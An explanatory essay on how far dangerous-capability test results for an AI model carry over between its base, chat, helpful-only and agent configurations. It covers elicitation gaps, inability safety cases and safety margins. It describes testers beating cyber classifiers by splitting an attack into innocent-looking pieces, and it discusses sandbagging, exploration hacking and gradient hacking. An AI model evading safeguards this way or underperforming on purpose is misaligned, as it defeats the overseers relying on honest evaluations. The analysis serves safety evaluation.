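# Whether dangerous-capability test results carry over between base, chat and agent versions of an AI model

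## One model, several configurations, one risk verdict

A large language model's behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called its weights, which the developer sets by training and then usually leaves unchanged. A company can run the same weights as a chat assistant on a website or as an agent that operates a computer, and it can keep a less restricted version for its own testers. Before releasing their most capable models, developers test whether those models could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. They test only some versions but publish a conclusion about the model as a whole. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how well test results carry over from one version to another.

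A 2026 release illustrates the problem unusually clearly. On 1 September, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The two have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release. Anthropic had already described their June predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as "two configurations" of one model.

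### What changes in the weights and what changes around them

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it. The developer has not yet trained it to act as an assistant or to refuse requests.

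Post-training follows the initial training and changes the weights again. Typically the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, then sets it many tasks and reinforces whatever scores well. Anthropic says it aims for an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's "constitution", a document of the values it wants the model to have. The result is usually a chat model, which answers a user in turns and has normally been trained to refuse harmful requests. Post-training also matters a good deal for performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements in general-purpose capabilities increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

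Developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, as training proceeds, and a test on an early snapshot may not match a test on the final one. Developers also make side branches. A helpful-only version has learned to follow instructions, but its developer has left out or removed the refusal training. It is used mainly for testing, because a model that refuses a dangerous task reveals little about whether it could do it. A fine-tuned variant has been trained further on narrower data, such as legal contracts or chemistry papers, by its developer or someone else. Both kinds of branch have their own weights, so the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 is a close relative of Mythos 5.1 rather than the same model. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Mythos 5.1.

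The remaining changes don't alter the model's weights. To make a chat product, a company adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message, and often classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor the conversation and can stop it. The system prompt alone can make a large difference. Anthropic tested the new model in two set-ups, both with the production classifiers switched off, using harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the programming interface, without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. On Anthropic's consumer chat site, with a nearly final system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The share of harmful responses fell from about one in nineteen to about one in two hundred.

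To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. The scaffold passes the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next command. This repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. Some scaffolds run several copies of a model together. Anthropic tested one in which five copies work in parallel and message each other, and another in which a lead agent creates helpers as needed. Tools can greatly change a score. On Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% unaided and 86.2% with a small computing environment and a tool for cropping images. Developers also post-train their models on tasks that involve tools, so agent work depends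 partly on the weights, but a model with this training becomes an agent only when someone supplies the scaffold.

A configuration is a particular combination of weights, prompts, scaffold, tools, safeguards and computing budget. Changing any one of these produces a different configuration.

### One request, three ways

Suppose the volunteer who maintains a charity's website writes that it has shown "502 Bad Gateway" since the morning's update and asks how to fix it.

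A base model treats the question as the beginning of a document. The most likely continuation may be the rest of a forum thread, with another visitor reporting the same fault, a moderator saying the question is a duplicate, and perhaps a correct answer further down. An experienced user would get better results by writing the start of a text that should contain the solution, such as the heading and first two steps of a repair manual.

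A chat model replies to the volunteer, explaining that the front server is getting no valid response from the program behind it and listing commands to find out why. The volunteer has to run them, paste back the output and apply the fix. If a command fails, the repair stops until the volunteer reports it.

In the agent version, the same chat model has a scaffold with a terminal on the server. The model writes a command to open the error log, and the scaffold runs it. The log shows that the program cannot start because the update renamed a settings file. The model corrects the name, restarts the program and confirms that the home page loads. The volunteer has typed one sentence and has learned nothing about servers.

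All three cases draw on much the same technical knowledge, but they differ greatly in how much skill and labour the human must supply. Estimating that amount is a large part of assessing the risk of a harmful task. A list of commands adds little for a criminal who can already write attack code, but an agent that corrects its own failed attempts might greatly help someone who can't.

### How test results become a verdict

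A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, tasks that could cause severe harm. The kind that takes the least time and effort to run is a question set. Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Question sets make it easy to compare models, but they measure knowledge that an attacker would still have to put to use.

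Agent tasks come closer to real harmful use. In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, the model worked in an isolated environment containing the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and a collection of known crashes. It had to turn a crash into an attack that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model. The environment lacked some of a real browser's defences, so the result is evidence about a crucial stage of an attack, not a whole attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built an early public collection of agent tasks, some of which take experienced people a week. METR was already trying to measure something that would hold across configurations, so it designed the tasks to avoid cases where success depends heavily on tooling or on the model's "disposition".

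In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker and judge how much the model helps them. Anthropic's reviewers worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its "uplift", or how much it helps a person beyond other available means, from 0 to 4. A 4 means the model offers rare insights that a world-leading expert could provide. The biology reviewers' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

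Human uplift trials measure that advantage, usually by comparing the results of people who have the model with those of people who do not. In a related exercise in the system card, every team had the model. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. Graders could not reliably tell the pathologists' plans from the microbiologists', and one microbiologist's team beat a pathologist's team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, but with only five teams and no group working unaided, the results are at best suggestive of how much it contributed.

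Developers compare such results with a threshold, the level of capability at which their safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Their conclusion, such as "below the threshold", is the risk verdict. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of a known kind. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 and judges, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2.

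Anthropic reached that verdict by weighing the evidence, not by applying a formula to the scores. Mythos 5.1 passed the thresholds Anthropic had set for notable performance on two automated tests of biological design and prediction, which the company uses as early signs of CB-2. Anthropic considers such skills necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It gave more weight to the red teamers' complaints: the model seldom produced new ideas, went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, and made errors that only a specialist would catch. The red teamers had mostly used an earlier helpful-only snapshot, so the verdict on the released model rests in part on evidence from a different set of weights.

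Anthropic told the helpful-only version to run political manipulation campaigns on simulated social media platforms. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the test's ceiling and the simulated users may be easier or harder to sway than people. The fully trained version refused to take part, so testing it alone would not have shown how well the model could run a campaign.

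### Two names, more than two configurations

Anthropic states in each part of the card which version it evaluated, a courtesy that readers need. The choices vary with the purpose of the test:

| Subject of the test | What Anthropic or its partners ran | Safeguards around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Mythos 5.1 through the programming interface | Off |
| Harmful requests in chat | The model without a system prompt, then with the chat site's system prompt | Production safeguards off in both |
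| Influence campaigns | Helpful-only version in a simulated social media scaffold | Off |
| Hidden malicious instructions in material that an agent reads | Fable 5.1 as an agent | Blocking classifiers on, with an older model as fallback |
| Behaviour of the full system | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | All classifiers and fallback for Fable 5.1; all but the cyber classifiers, and no fallback, for Mythos 5.1 |

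The product names are ambiguous about which configuration produced a score. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and more permissive safeguards in another, and each description fits some of the runs. "Fable 5.1" can mean either the weights plus a system prompt or the full product with its safeguards.

In the guarded product, a detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1. It reasoned that users would get roughly what Opus 4.8 can do, because the classifiers had fired consistently across all its cyber capability tests, and concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker nothing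 beyond that. The argument is reasonable as long as the classifiers fire. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get past them and never obtained a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, its testers split the job into innocent-looking pieces, had Fable 5.1 do some of them, and produced a working attack with the help of a weaker model.

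Safeguards can also change results on tasks they aren't meant to affect. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of engineering and scientific tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The developer and blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in which Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks have nothing to do with cyberattacks. The difference is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. Another of Anthropic's coding tests, in which Fable 5.1 ran with classifiers on and Opus 5 as the fallback, shows how this happens. Opus 5 completed at least one turn in 72% of the runs, though under 1% of all turns. The volunteer with the broken web server might occasionally get part of the repair from a different model.

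Applying one risk verdict to configurations that share weights can cause errors, and their direction depends on the property being assessed. When it launched the June pair, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, for Mythos 5, and said Fable 5's would be similar "given that they are the same underlying model". For the September pair, Anthropic ran a behavioural audit with the classifiers and the fallback in place. Fable 5.1 came out slightly worse on several measures because the fallback model, which was less well behaved, sometimes took over the conversation. That model was also less able to give dangerous help. A verdict carried over from the same model without these safeguards would therefore have slightly understated Fable 5.1's misaligned behaviour and overstated its capacity for harm.

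Someone who wants to know what Fable 5.1 could do in a better scaffold, or what a thief could do with the bare weights after further training, has to infer it from tests of other configurations. When does a result for one configuration justify a conclusion about the others?

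## When a result for one configuration supports a conclusion about another

Whether a result carries over depends first on whether the conclusion is that a model can do something or that it can't. One successful configuration is enough to show that it can. Mythos 5.1 turned browser crashes into working attacks in Anthropic's test environment, which showed that those weights could do it, and failures in ten other set-ups would not have changed that. A conclusion that a model can't do something has to hold for every set-up an attacker might use, including ones nobody at the company has thought of. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, therefore argues that unless testers specify how they drew out a model's performance, their claim is only about a testing configuration.

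A successful test result doesn't always show that the model has the capability. The model may have memorised the solution, or a faulty scoring program may have recorded a failure as a success. In its guidelines for testing agents, METR (2024) tells evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation before they discard a high score. A success is also relevant to a given attacker only if that attacker can access the configuration tested. For example, Anthropic's helpful-only version scored highly in simulated influence campaigns, but those scores don't show that a visitor to the chat site could get the same help.

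### The best score within reach

Some notation makes the asymmetry exact. Let c be a configuration and s(c) its average score on a dangerous task. An actor with budget b, which covers money, time, skill and access, can assemble some set of configurations, C(b). The score that matters for that actor is the highest in the set:

S(b) = max s(c), taken over every c in C(b)

The configurations a person can reach depend largely on their access to the model. A visitor to a chat site can vary the prompts and try ways around refusals. An API customer can also build a scaffold. Someone who holds the weights can do all of that and retrain the model. Each step adds configurations and removes none, so S(b) never falls as the budget grows.

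A tester measures s(c) for one or a few configurations. If the actor could reach a tested configuration, its score is a lower bound on S(b). A lower bound at or above the threshold T is enough to conclude "it can". To conclude "it cannot", the tester needs an upper bound below T, and a lower bound of 40 percent is compatible with an upper bound of 45 or 95 percent. The difference between the measured score and S(b) is called the elicitation gap.

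Testers can put an upper limit on an actor's capabilities by testing a configuration stronger than any the actor could put together. If that configuration fails, the actor's will fail too. This is why Anthropic ran its cyber tests with the classifiers off and used a helpful-only version in its influence campaign tests. But it is difficult to know whether the tested configuration is the stronger one.

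### The inability argument

A developer who concludes that a model is below a threshold is making an inability argument, whether or not anyone writes it down. Written out in full, it forms part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives a standard form of the argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a version for cyberattacks that runs from models of the risk to stand-in tasks, then to the settings of the tests, and finally to the results. Stripped down, the argument has four premises:

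1. A model that fails the test tasks could not carry out the real attack.
2. The tested configuration was at least as strong as any the actor could assemble.
3. The model did as well on the tasks as it was able to.
4. The distance between the score and the threshold is wide enough to cover later improvements.

Testers can't ask a model to spread a disease, so they set tasks that an attacker would have to manage along the way. *Safety Cases* gives the example of opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as a stand-in for surviving and earning money on the internet. Failure at an easy step rules out the whole plan only if an attacker couldn't skip that step, so the usual objection to the choice of tasks is that an attacker could cause the harm another way.

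Google DeepMind faced this objection over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because that would take both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers, counters that one bad change, approved under ordinary oversight, can do enormous damage without stealth. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty code. CrowdStrike is the better example, since the reviewers put severe harm at $1 billion or more and Knight Capital's loss was smaller.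 Both were accidents, and neither shows that a model would get the necessary access, but they undermine the claim that severe harm requires expert stealth. A developer can respond by limiting its conclusion to the routes to harm it has examined and by paying outsiders to look for more. *Safety Cases* recommends that regulators read a "risk case" by such outsiders alongside the developer's own document.

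The comparison of strength is difficult when it is unclear what the developer tested. DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks an inability case from DeepMind, lists as an open and serious objection that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the evaluated model lacked. The reply is to specify first who would build the configuration. A competent team can try to exceed "any configuration that a small group of amateurs could build in a year", whereas "any configuration" is hopeless as a target. METR advises evaluators to use the best scaffold they have and, if several versions of a model exist, the one that scores highest. METR's example protocol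 (2024) adds a computing budget worth at least twice the human labour that the task would take.

Many test failures have nothing to do with a model's ability. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it across almost all tasks, as when a program cuts off the instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. Evaluators should fix such failures or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix, and it counts as a failure if a good-faith effort to remove it in advance has not worked. Some failures fall between the two because a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it exhausts its budget. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. It also acknowledges that treating a fixable failure as real makes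 a model look weaker than it is, and that the reverse mistake makes it look stronger.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is harder to detect because no bug or refusal reveals it. Researchers usually check for it by training the model on the task and seeing whether its score jumps.

The remaining premise may stop being true over time. Inability arguments often depend on the model lacking abilities that customers want. DeepMind's reviewers observed that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so a developer that improves its product is steadily weakening its own argument. The reviewers asked for a statement of what behaviour would show that the case no longer held. If the developer keeps control of the model, it can reply that the margin only has to last until the next test.

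That reply holds only for a time, because models keep improving. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would serve for early systems, but that once models crossed the thresholds, they would be replaced by arguments that something prevents the harm. This has partly happened with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can no longer argue inability for CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but still does so for CB-2.

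### Standing in for an attacker and for the model

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer examines what testers must assume. Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a test meant to set an upper limit on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as the number of backdoors per month that a model inserts into a company's code. Testers choose the measure, construct a similar but safe task, elicit the best performance they can, and extrapolate from that to the original measure. An ordinary benchmark score does not by itself meet this definition, because it gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

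Clymer then separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a person could get from the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or retraining it. A red team stands in for the attacker, so the limit holds only if the team is at least as capable. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the likely lone terrorists and have better skills. If someone later publishes a better scaffold, the team can read about it too. The comparison therefore depends mostly on labour and expertise, which an outsider can check.

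Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses the risk that the model itself will behave differently in use than in testing, because real inputs may trigger behaviour that the test inputs did not. The developer therefore tests a substitute that is at least as dangerous as the released model could turn out to be. For example, a helpful-only version instructed to insert backdoors stands in for a model that might insert them unprompted. Clymer calls both kinds of substitute "bounding adversaries".

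In the notation above, human-bounding elicitation is the search through C(b) for the best configuration. Generalization-bounding elicitation tests whether the s(c) that testers record matches the s(c) that will occur in use. Success at one doesn't make up for failure at the other. A skilled red team can still record too low a score if the model sandbags, and an unimaginative team can miss the best configuration even if the model doesn't sandbag.

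According to Redwood Research's post, whether a helpful-only version is a good enough substitute depends on how widely the model underperforms. An aversion to harmful tasks probably affects many tasks, so including a few dangerous ones in the training examples should remove it. But a model might sandbag only on the few tests that decide its release, and general helpfulness training might not change that. Developers can then either show that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging or train it on the dangerous task itself.

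Suppose a developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five, which include a task about colluding with other models. If the model holds back only on collusion, the training won't correct this, and a low score on that task is little evidence that the model can't do it. Random assignment would solve the problem if there were thousands of tasks. With ten, the developer has to consider directly whether the model would have held back on the training half too.

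### How far training on the task can be trusted

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had ranked these methods in 2023 by what each one takes for granted.

| How testers try to draw out the ability | What must hold before failure counts as inability |
|---|---|
| Prompts alone | The model is not gaming the test |
| Reinforcement learning on the task, which rewards successful attempts | The model is not avoiding the attempts that would earn a reward ("exploration hacking") |
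| Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples from the same pool as the test questions | The model cannot steer its own training so that the lesson fails to take ("gradient hacking") |

Hubinger expected prompting alone to become unreliable as models got better at recognising tests. Reinforcement learning is stronger, but it only rewards what the model tries, so it can't reinforce good attempts if the model never makes any. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on good attempts supplied to it. To defeat this, a model would need to predict how training would change it and arrange its reasoning to counteract the change. Hubinger thought this so difficult that evaluators could probably trust the method until models were well beyond human ability.

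Some later evidence favours that view. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* draws on attempts to build models that resist modification. In one such method, developers controlled the data and the whole training process, yet several hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently overcame the resistance. A model trying to resist on its own would have fewer means of doing so than those developers had. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning of roughly human-level models, and better methods of resistance may emerge.

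Redwood Research's post describes more mundane failures. Human demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them, and they may teach the wrong method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to work like a human might well do worse than one that kept its own approach. People also can't demonstrate what they can't do themselves. Clymer concludes that the effectiveness of elicitation is "a messy empirical question".

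The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Hubinger mainly asks whether a model could resist training, and Clymer mainly asks whether the training was any good. If a model still fails after training on human examples, it can't do the task the way humans do. That is nearly enough to conclude that it can't answer a question set with an answer key, but much less conclusive for a week-long intrusion into a computer network, which a program might carry out quite differently from a person.

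### How wide the margin should be

A safety margin is the distance a developer keeps between a measured score, s(c), and a threshold, T, to allow for the elicitation gap. With a margin of m, the developer requires s(c) + m to be less than T before concluding that the model is below the threshold. This inference is sound only if the true gap, including any improvements made before the next test, is no larger than m.

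Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a set of cyber tasks, and the developer has set the threshold at 60. An extra 8 points from better prompts and scaffolds would leave the model below the threshold, but an extra 28 would put it above. The developer's verdict therefore depends on an estimate of how much untried improvements would raise the score. Gains of both sizes are realistic. In an early experiment with GPT-4, METR (2024) measured a gain of 26 points from OpenAI's post-training and a further 8 points, which could have been chance, from METR's own work on agents.

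The comparison also needs a separate margin for sampling error. If the 40 percent comes from 50 tasks, each run once, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 14 points either way. The true average could then be as high as 54, and adding the margin of 8 gives 62, which is above the threshold, so the earlier conclusion no longer holds. Under METR's protocol, evaluators repeat the runs until the interval no longer includes the threshold, or else treat the model as above it.

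Points on one test don't translate into points on another, so it is hard to use past improvements to decide how wide a margin should be. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers take a model trained with an amount of computing C, add an enhancement, such as a tool, a prompting method or a short round of fine-tuning, and record the new score. They then estimate C′, the amount of training computing an unenhanced model would have needed to reach the same score. The gain is C′ divided by C.

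Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. In one case, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a second model, trained as a checker, picked the best. Together they beat a plain model trained with about 26 times as much compute, so the enhancement was worth more than that increase. Training the checker took about 0.05 percent of the original training compute, but each answer then took around 200 times as much compute to produce.

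An evaluator who knows how the test score rises with training compute can convert a gain in this unit into a margin in points. Suppose that in the invented case every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. An enhancement equivalent to 5 times the compute then adds about 10 points, which raises the model's score from 40 to about 50 and leaves it below the threshold. An enhancement equivalent to 26 times the compute adds about 21 points, which raises the score to about 61, just over the threshold.

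However, this unit gives enormous gains when scores barely improve with more training compute. Davidson and colleagues fitted one estimate of 1.2 million, for a mathematics model that took a majority vote among its answers, and thought some of these estimates implausible. They ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they relied on may have overstated the methods' benefits. For agents, the ratio can be meaningless, since no amount of training lets a model browse the web without a browser.

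Estimates of the yearly rate are even rougher. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos estimated a gain of about tenfold a year by guessing how well different enhancements combine. Other defensible guesses gave yearly gains from fourfold to fortyfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes an informal Anthropic estimate of threefold. Over two years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to ninefold, while a tenfold gain compounds to a hundredfold. Lifland and colleagues came to regard the unit as seriously flawed and recommended that forecasters track raw performance instead.

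These figures come mostly from models and methods of 2020 to 2023, so they may be a poor guide to current agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do, which would shrink the part of the margin needed for scaffolds. The hypothesis does not cover gains from further fine-tuning.

A developer can build a margin into its pass criteria instead of adding points to a score. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Whichever method a developer uses, outsiders need to know the size of the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 percent on this point because the developer acknowledged uncertainty about later enhancements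 but did not specify its margin. A reader of such a framework can't tell whether the margin is 8 points or 28.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The notation so far describes capability, the best result that an actor could get. Propensity is what a model tends to do in a given setting. Hubinger distinguished between whether a model could do a task if it were trying and when it would actually try. Testers measure capability by looking for the highest score, but to measure propensity they need to know how often a behavior occurs across the situations that will arise in use. That frequency can change with the setting even when the model's capability does not. The drop in harmful responses when Anthropic added a system prompt was a change in propensity.

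A chat model might score zero on a set of questions about weapons because it refuses to answer any of them. That score is almost no evidence of what someone who stole the weights could get from the model, since a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the refusals. For someone who can only use the model through the website, zero may really be the best score they can get, even after trying everything. But that depends on the safeguards, and the evidence that they hold has to come from people trying to break them.

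*Safety Cases* illustrates the point with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, is in jail, or doesn't steal. Only the first reason supports an inability argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) blurs this distinction in an example that pairs training that enforces refusal with the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal can't support a claim that broad, because modifying the system can remove it.

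*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of models with public weights, multiplies a model's tendency to answer dangerous questions by its ability. With invented numbers, a model that could answer 80 percent of the questions correctly but responds to only 5 percent of them has an effective score of 4 percent. Without refusals, its score would be 80 percent. The product is a fair description of one configuration, but the 4 percent doesn't carry over to a version without refusals, because it is low due to the refusals and not a lack of ability. Even the 80 percent would be a proxy, since the study measures ability on harmless questions.

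S(b) is a maximum over everything the actor could reach, including prompts that nobody has found yet. If an attacker with a month to spare would find a prompt that brings out an ability, the ability counts, and today's low score is an elicitation gap. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. Testers can't try every prompt, but they can change the model itself and see what appears. Research listed by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that such changes can give conservative estimates of what unfamiliar prompts will achieve.

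If fine-tuning succeeds where every prompt has failed, it may have uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) attributes the difference to the information in the training examples, since examples richer than the model's original data can produce behaviour that the original training would not have. The distinction is irrelevant for an attacker who holds the weights and could obtain the same examples, because they can train the model to do the task either way. But it matters a great deal for someone using the model through a website, because a clever prompt won't produce an ability that the testers had to teach.

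### Why released weights need a wider margin

Drawing such conclusions becomes harder over time because the set of configurations that an actor can reach changes. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy permanently. Other people then write better scaffolds, assemble better training examples and publish what they learn, while the same money buys more computing. Old configurations remain available alongside the new ones, so the best score achievable on a fixed budget can only stay the same or rise.

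Progress on other models can also improve a model's performance after it is tested. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, far more than scaffolds it wrote for itself. A developer testing a model on the day of release can't include help from models that don't exist yet. These gains presumably have a limit. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2, a model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. But nobody knows in advance where that limit lies for a given model and task.

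For this reason Clymer doubts that a developer of open weights could find a red team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer would instead have to forecast the gains and build them into the margin, with estimates as uncertain as the ones above. Under METR's protocol, the adjustment also depends on what the company is deciding. Before publishing weights, it should allow for whatever fine-tuning others might do, and before training a larger model, for the effect of the extra compute.

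A company that hosts a model on its own servers can assume that methods will stay the same for the next few months, test against the best current ones, and test again when they improve. If the new score is too high, it can add safeguards, withdraw a tool or take the model offline. Davidson and colleagues therefore thought that close monitoring might reduce the need for a large buffer. This approach depends on retesting often enough to keep up with progress, and even more on security. If someone steals the weights, the company can no longer withdraw them, and the buffer has to last for as long as the thief keeps the copy instead of only until the next test.

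## From base model to chat model: does post-training add abilities or bring them out?

A developer has a base model before it has a chat model, so testing the base model could warn it of danger before it pays for the rest of the training. The base model is also the starting point for anyone who downloads or steals its weights. How much a base-model test reveals about the finished product depends on what post-training does. A thorough test could set an upper limit on what later versions can do if post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to use, but not if it adds new ones.

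### One scaffold, three versions of GPT-4

In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) compared three versions of GPT-4: the base model, the version OpenAI launched in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. It put all three in the same simple scaffold, which could run system commands and Python programs, and added a short example of an agent at work to the base model's prompt.

The agents faced 195 tasks in 12 families, such as repairing a faulty server, solving programming puzzles or building a small web service. Questions and estimates carried about 60 percent of the weight in the total score. Each task had a budget of 500,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. METR meant this to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need, and scores had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

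The base model succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks, plus or minus 2, and the June 2023 version on 30 percent, plus or minus 6. This 25-point gain is about as large as the one METR saw when it replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. A developer that had set a threshold at 20 percent and tested only the base model would have judged the model far below the threshold and then sold a product well above it.

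METR next kept the June weights and worked on the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for calling tools and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at each step and chose among them with a reward model, a version of the same model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. Together, these changes raised the score to 38 percent, plus or minus 6, a gain that could be due to chance. Two open-source agents, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model. For these models, OpenAI's post-training mattered more than METR's work on the scaffold, though newer models and scaffolds may differ.

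METR gave several reasons to distrust the exact numbers. It had spent only a day or two on prompting the base model and thought more work would probably narrow the gap. It had also chosen tasks it expected to be suitably difficult for agents of the time, which tends to exaggerate the differences between them. Other limitations may have made METR's own improvements look too small. It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's interface, and it had not tried several obvious methods, such as training on human demonstrations. Few of the tasks were dangerous, and OpenAI's training may have left more room for improvement on dangerous tasks.

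A score of 5 percent is low enough to raise doubts about what the test measured. Fifty of the tasks, carrying a fifth of the total weight, came from GPQA, a set of hard science questions that normally offer four options. If METR kept that format, an agent that guessed at random on those and failed everything else would have scored about 5 percent. GPT-4's base model surely knew more than this score suggests. It presumably failed many tasks because it didn't behave like an agent, for instance because it didn't write commands in the right form or submit an answer at the end.

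Better prompts can recover some of the ability that such failures hide. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can post-train other models, reports an average score of 7.5 percent for a group of base models without examples in the prompt. Adding a few examples raised the average to 18.1 percent, about a quarter of the way to the 51.1 percent that the developers' own instruction-tuned versions reached. Post-training by the best AI agent raised it to 23.2 percent, so in March 2026 someone with only base weights and an agent to train them would still have fallen far short of the developers' results.

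Testing a base model on agent tasks has since become easier. *APTBench* (2025) converts records of successful agent runs into multiple-choice and text-completion questions, because base models struggle with complex instructions and long exchanges. Scores on these questions correlate closely with the abilities of the finished agents. The correlation helps a developer choose between two base models, but it does not show whether the finished agent will cross a threshold. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) uses METR's more direct method, adapting existing scaffolds so that a base model can carry out whole tasks by continuing text, with no change to its weights. Developers can then track how the model's ability to explore, edit, test and recover from errors develops across pretraining snapshots.

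Base models have changed too. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a 30-billion-parameter base model trained on agent behaviour before any post-training. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.) After the same post-training, this model consistently beat an ordinary base model of the same size, although the results still varied a good deal with the post-training data. A base model like this may be much better at working in a loop than GPT-4's base model was, so METR's sixfold difference can't be used as a conversion factor for current models.

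### What many attempts reveal

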